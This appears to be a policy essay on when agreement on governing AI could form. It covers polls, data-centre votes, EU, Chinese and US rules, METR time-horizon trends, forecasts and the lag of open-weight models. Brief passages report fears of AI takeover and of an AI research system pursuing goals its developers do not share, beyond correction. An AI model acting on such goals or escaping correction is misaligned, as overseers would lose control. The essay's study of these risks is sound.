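These polls are good evidence of widespread unease but weaker evidence of support for any particular law. Hardly anyone opposes "independent safety standards" in the abstract, and the Quinnipiac question mentioned only one drawback, slower development. In the 1970s, opposition to nuclear plants varied by 40 points depending on how strongly the question assured people of the plants' safety, and answers about AI may be just as sensitive to wording.

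### Data centres and the 2026 midterms

In September, pollsters asked 1,502 registered voters how much they cared about 13 issues, and AI came last (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The group that commissioned the poll had no reason to play the issue down, since its founder, Alex Bores, is a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. In a Republican firm's poll after the November elections, 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

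Other questions made the issue look more important. Navigator found that 21% of Americans put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025 but far below the 61% who chose inflation. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, a major factor in their vote. These results are compatible, because a voter who cares most about prices can still dislike a data centre that might raise the local electricity bill.

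That dislike affected local votes on 3 November, when the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests on data centres and other developments. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. More than half of the contests were in Ohio, where *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five towns that banned data centres outright and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Communities where development is disputed are more likely to hold such votes, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. But Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

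It is harder to say whether AI decided any races for Congress or governor. Opponents of data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that well-funded groups favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring AI. But Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans generally supported data centres, so many losing Republicans would have had such records even if no voter cared about AI.

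The explanation about harm to bystanders, which fitted cars in the 1920s, also fits data centres well. People who never use a chatbot can still worry about a nearby data centre's noise, its water use and its effect on their electricity bills. But a town that refuses a data centre affects only where companies build, not how they test their models.

### Citizens' panels with little power

Organised deliberation about AI began before ChatGPT. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it, and in 2020 more than 1,200 people and organisations responded to its consultation on possible rules. Ordinary citizens have also taken part, usually in small numbers.

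One of the more influential exercises took place in Britain in 2019. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, helped to organise two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester. The jurors considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. They generally put accuracy first in medicine, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. In 2020 the regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance advising organisations to fit their explanations to the context. As with the British research council's workshops on nanotechnology, the body that sought the public's views also put them into practice.

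Later panels had weaker links to decisions. In November 2023, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. A separate "People's Panel" of 11 members of the public observed public events held around the summit and made recommendations that no government had to answer. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU Council. European negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only later policy.

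Companies have run larger exercises. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI, and most accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. That shift is a reason to read ordinary polls cautiously, though Meta sponsored the event and chose its subject. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Participants voted on one another's statements without meeting to discuss them, so the exercise was more like an elaborate survey than a jury.

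Companies and ministers chose when to consult people about AI, what to ask and whether to act on the answers. None of these panels was in the position of the Cambridge review board of 1976, which advised a council that could ban the research.

### Binding rules in Europe, China and the United States

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on AI so far. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions. A separate part covers general-purpose models and requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

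The EU AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Eurostat found that about a third of Europeans aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, so those duties took effect when adoption was between 10% and 50%. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Parliament and the member states agreed on the delay in 2026. Employers and banks can meanwhile build high-risk systems into their routines, which will make the rules harder to apply.

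China acted faster. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules also forbid content that threatens state power, so they protect the government's control of speech as well as users' safety. They exempt research that companies do not offer to the public.

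The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs and safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has agreed to act on narrower harms. In 2025 it criminalized publishing sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, in a bill that passed the House 409 to 2.

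States have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems but postponed it before it took effect.

Some companies and Republican politicians want a single national standard in place of these laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. The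 industry has also entered electoral politics through Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The network announced about $100 million in funding in 2025 and supported candidates from both parties, according to Mills.

### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next substantial steps followed a summit in September 2026, when the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

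Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). An incident channel could help in a crisis even without a treaty. But neither government has accepted a published limit on what its companies may build, and outsiders cannot check compliance with an unwritten promise.

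### Which stages AI has reached

The table compares American debate with the share of American adults who use chatbots. It lists Meta's forum as the organised deliberation and California's law on large developers as the binding decision.

| Stage of debate | Against 10% (2023) | Against about 50% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert warning (1960) | 63-year lead | 66-year lead |
| Public controversy (2023) | Same year | 3-year lead |
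| Organised deliberation (2023) | Same year | 3-year lead |
| Binding decision (2025) | 2-year lag | 1-year lead |
| Settlement | Not reached | Not reached |

The same California law came in the year that AI use among firms reached 10% on the older Census question, and before AI reached the 10% marker for most whole tasks. AI rules are therefore arriving earlier, relative to adoption, than the American rules on car safety or social media did.

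AI's rating is most generous in the row for binding decisions, because California's law mainly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, and doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. Americans who want independent safety standards don't yet have a law that provides them.

Europe and the United States have not settled how to regulate AI either. European legislators postponed a central part of their AI law before it applied, and the American president is trying to overturn state laws that are less than three years old. The Senate voted 99–1 against leaving AI without state rules for ten years, but the senators in that majority may not agree on what the rules should be.

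## When could agreement on governing AI form, relative to the spread of its capabilities

The time left for agreement on governing AI depends on how fast the best models improve, how soon others can obtain a model with the same abilities, and how quickly people start using it. *Capability diffusion* is the spread of an ability from its first developer to others. A law can come before widespread use but after diffusion, because a model that few people use may already be free to download.

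"Agreement" here means a settlement rather than a single law. Binding decisions can come much sooner, as they already have in Europe, China and several American states.

### How fast the best models are improving

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people doing a set of tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

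*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

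The doubling time is more certain than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure for a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

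What the trend means for ordinary work is much less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

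*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's tests with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. This is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a company could hand over to AI, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the tests by only 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, which would make the delay longer.

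### Forecasts for 2027

The most striking recent forecasts rely heavily on a report that the public can read only in part. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with unusual access to the company's internal evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

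The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

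Their forecasts have changed a lot within a year:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their well-known scenario, AI 2027. They later raised this to about 75%.
- By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
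- Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that it now infers from METR's report.

Other forecasters have had similar trouble. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

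Forecasts of AI progress still vary widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and many others remain sceptical. A forecast that can move by more than a year in one quarter is a poor basis for a legislative timetable, but it is still a reason to prepare rules that would work if the early dates proved right.

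### How soon others catch up

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained model's files, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from each major open-weight model's release to the first day a public proprietary model had scored at least as well.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
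|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows again until the next release. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had equally capable private models earlier, so the lag behind the leading laboratories' best models is probably longer.

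How far open-weight models lag also depends on the capability. In cybersecurity, they were six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A good score does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding jobs that drove Anthropic's revenue growth.

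Price also affects how quickly capabilities spread. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that one open model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. Mozilla also calculated from METR's data that the time horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models would soon catch up. But METR's newer estimate for the best models is 3.6 months, which suggests that closed models are not improving more slowly than open ones.

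These lags are shorter than the time governments usually need. China's rules on generative AI, among the fastest so far, took effect almost nine months after ChatGPT's release. If a government starts drafting a rule only when a leading model shows a dangerous ability, people will probably be able to download a model with that ability before the rule takes effect, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

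Banning open weights would not stop theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the weights. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies got past even the Manhattan Project's security at Los Alamos, and that a similar leak would leave an AI developer very little time for safety research before rivals caught up.

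### Two calculations about slow laws

Use is the third speed, and here the logistic curve helps. If everyone eventually adopts a technology, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor in every equal period. That ratio is 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 1 to 1 at 50%, so it grows ninefold in between. If the climb from 10% to 50% takes T years and a law takes L years from the 10% mark, the ratio when the law arrives is

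9^(L/T − 1)

Suppose the law takes seven years, a little less than the almost eight Britain took to get from its green paper on internet safety to enforceable duties to protect children. Adoption would by then be 84% if T is four years (about 5.2 users per non-user), and more than 99% if T is two years (243 users per non-user).

| Years from 10% to 50% | Adoption if the law takes 2 years | If it takes 4 years | If it takes 7 years |
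|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 84% |
| 3 | 32% | 68% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | Over 99% |

American chatbot use took roughly three years to go from 10% to about 50%, so the middle row is closest to recent experience. The calculation is not a forecast, because use may level off well below 100% and the time it takes to pass a law varies. A law can still be useful if it arrives when use is at 84%. The American car safety law of 1966 saved many lives, although there was already more than one car per household.

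Models' abilities could also grow substantially while legislators work. The European Union's AI Act took about 39 months, from 2021 to 2024, to go from proposal to entry into force. If the length of the longest task that models can complete half the time doubled every 3.6 months, it would double nearly 11 times over a period that long, growing about 1,800-fold. The pace during the EU's debate was closer to one doubling every seven months, which gives between five and six doublings, or almost 50-fold growth.

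This is not a forecast either. Starting from 27 hours, 11 more doublings would mean tasks that take a person about 25 years of full-time work, and nobody knows whether the measure means anything at that length. Doublings are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore improve its horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so the finding is mainly a reason not to equate recent doublings with earlier ones.

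Both calculations are reasons to write laws that do not depend on a list of current AI abilities. The British fertility regulator can license techniques that nobody had invented when Parliament created it. An AI regulator with similar powers could respond to a new ability without waiting three years for an amendment.

### Agreement before the ability is widespread

In the earliest scenario, governments and developers agree on rules while only a few companies have the most dangerous AI capabilities. British IVF is the closest case, because the law came when the treatment was still rare and a regulator handled later disputes. But British scientists did not have to give up anything they could already do, whereas AI companies would have to postpone work they are eager to do and their investors have funded.

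If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there may be only a year or so to agree on how to govern AI. They therefore want an industry-wide pause first, to allow time for an international agreement. If their date is several years too early, ordinary legislation might be fast enough.

The signs of agreement would be a law requiring permission before a company trains or releases certain models, rival companies jointly stopping the same kind of work, and a published agreement between the United States and China that lets each side check the other's compliance. Another voluntary promise would be much weaker evidence. Scientists' voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been enough once a powerful technology left the laboratory, according to an article in Issues in Science and Technology that draws on the histories of nuclear physics and genetic engineering.

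### Agreement after a trigger event

An accident or scandal could bring about agreement within months, even after years of argument had failed to. For example, an American car safety bill was already before Congress when General Motors apologised to Nader, and it became law within six months. But the Cambridge Analytica scandal led to no comparable law.

The most useful sign is therefore whether a detailed bill, with technical standards a regulator could apply, exists before anything goes wrong. It also matters whether companies must report serious incidents and whether investigators can establish what an AI system did. If the cause remains in doubt, each side can interpret the event to suit its existing view.

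A trigger event also tends to determine what the agreement is about. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might lead to strict rules on hacking abilities and none on anything else. The opportunity may also be brief. Hatz describes how, between 1944 and 1951, leading figures seriously considered plans for international control of nuclear technology that would normally have seemed naive, but none of the plans succeeded.

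### Narrow rules without general agreement

Legislators may keep acting on particular harms while the larger dispute continues, which would be the least change from the present. The polygraph, or lie detector, has a similar history. An American court refused to admit its results as evidence in the 1920s, and scientists later helped to keep it out of courtrooms, but employers adopted it anyway. A 1983 government report estimated that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring. Congress did not ban most private employers from using it until 1988.

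The courts ruled on the particular use in each case, and the technology spread where their rules did not apply. Something similar could happen if legislators regulate AI in hiring and medicine but leave general-purpose models unregulated. Signs of this would be large majorities for laws on sexual images or children's chatbots, product liability verdicts in place of statutes, and repeated failure to pass a broader bill.

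Narrow rules can still do a lot of good. They also give regulators experience that would help if a trigger event later made broader rules possible.

### Lasting division

Rich societies can adopt opposite rules for the same technology and keep them for decades, as the United States and the European Union have with GM crops and France and Austria have with nuclear power. Signs of a lasting division over AI would be companies permanently withholding products from some countries, governments banning each other's models, and American states and the federal government still fighting in court over AI rules years from now.

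Lasting disagreement between countries would cause little trouble where AI's effects stay local. One country could let software choose job candidates while its neighbour forbade it. Austria's refusal to open a nuclear reactor at least prevented an accident at that reactor, but a country that refuses to build a model with dangerous hacking abilities can still be attacked by someone using another country's model. Lasting disagreement therefore offers less protection from such models than it did from GM food.

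### AI is many technologies

All four scenarios could happen at once, because AI is many technologies with different users and harms. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the loosely defined fields that are hardest to regulate. Facial recognition, for example, has its own timetable. In American government tests of nearly 200 programs, false matches were up to 100 times more common for West African men than for eastern European men. Police can buy such programs while disputes about superintelligence remain unresolved.

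This objection holds for particular uses of AI, and it makes any single date for "agreement on AI" doubtful. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because a rule on how companies test and release a model affects all of its uses, which may include writing essays, screening job applicants and finding flaws in software.

### A few developers as gatekeepers

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, with Google close behind. By Parson's account, such concentration makes risks easier to control, which makes AI more like nuclear power or early genetic engineering than the car.

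That advantage for early agreement is temporary, because each new ability stays with the leading companies for only a few months, until an open-weight model matches it. The companies are also competitors with a financial interest in release, so leaving release decisions to them would repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. An independent gatekeeper could require tests before release, but it would need authority over open-weight developers too. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and safety work can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

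Some proposals would control advanced chips, much as governments control uranium. Such controls could slow the training of new models, including open ones, but would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

### International rivalry and the nuclear analogy

An American law cannot by itself settle how AI is governed when the best open-weight model is Chinese. Most of the earlier histories offer little help with this problem because countries could act alone, as Britain could in regulating IVF. Many writers therefore turn to nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

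Critics object that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI's development, and experts disagree more about its dangers. AI is also hard to detect, because a model is a file that someone can copy in secret, while a uranium plant is something inspectors can look for. These differences are good reasons not to assume that an inspection agency designed for reactors would work for AI.

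Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. A failed policy can still teach something, and the nuclear plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss ambitious plans today. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control over dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain by keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. This lesson is about what rivals will accept, so it does not depend on whether AI resembles uranium. China is unlikely to accept a limit that would preserve an American lead.

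In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, and some journals held papers back. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that an American journal was printing fewer papers on fission, took this as a sign that the danger was real, and pressed Moscow harder to act. Today, Anthropic's redactions may protect its lead for a while, but they also leave legislators and rival governments to guess how fast AI research is accelerating.

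Cooperation can start with less sensitive matters. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust because it can expose secrets. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026 probably requires less trust than inspecting either side's models would. It is a plausible first step, but it does not show that the two governments are close to accepting limits.

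### Could AI speed up deliberation?

The calculations above may be too pessimistic, because they assume that AI speeds up technology but not politics. AI can summarise thousands of consultation responses, compare drafts of a law and help opponents find wording they both accept. In a 2024 experiment by Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, British participants preferred group statements drafted by an AI system to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

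Using AI to draft and mediate would help most with technical work. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were not ready, and faster drafting might have prevented some of that delay. AI would help less with conflicts of interest. American workers waited decades for accident compensation mainly because legislators had not taken up the problem, and mediating between drafts does not make legislators act. People can also use AI to flood a consultation with artificial responses, which would make public opinion harder to judge than it was in GM Nation?, Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops.

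### Harms that allow no late correction

Americans could make driving safer after mass adoption because drivers gradually replaced their old cars with safer models. Software is sometimes easier to correct, since a company can update a chatbot for all its users in a day. Trying the technology first can therefore be reasonable for a chatbot that flatters its users or a program that ranks job applicants unfairly. Victims of an unfair program still suffer in the meantime, but a later rule can stop further harm.

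Agreeing on rules after a capability has spread fails if nobody can take the capability back. A published model does not wear out, and its users don't have to install updates. If the model helped someone make a biological weapon, a law passed the following year would not remove the model from their computer. Lifland and colleagues fear an even larger failure, in which a company builds more powerful AI systems using an AI system that does research but does not share its developers' goals. A government might then have no chance to correct the mistake.

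Early fears about a technology can be wrong, as they were about recombinant DNA, and a mistaken restriction on AI could delay useful medicines. Governments could limit this risk by requiring independent tests only for a few dangerous abilities before a company releases a model, and correcting problems with most uses later. For open-weight models, those tests would have to happen before the weights were published, even if the model had no users yet.
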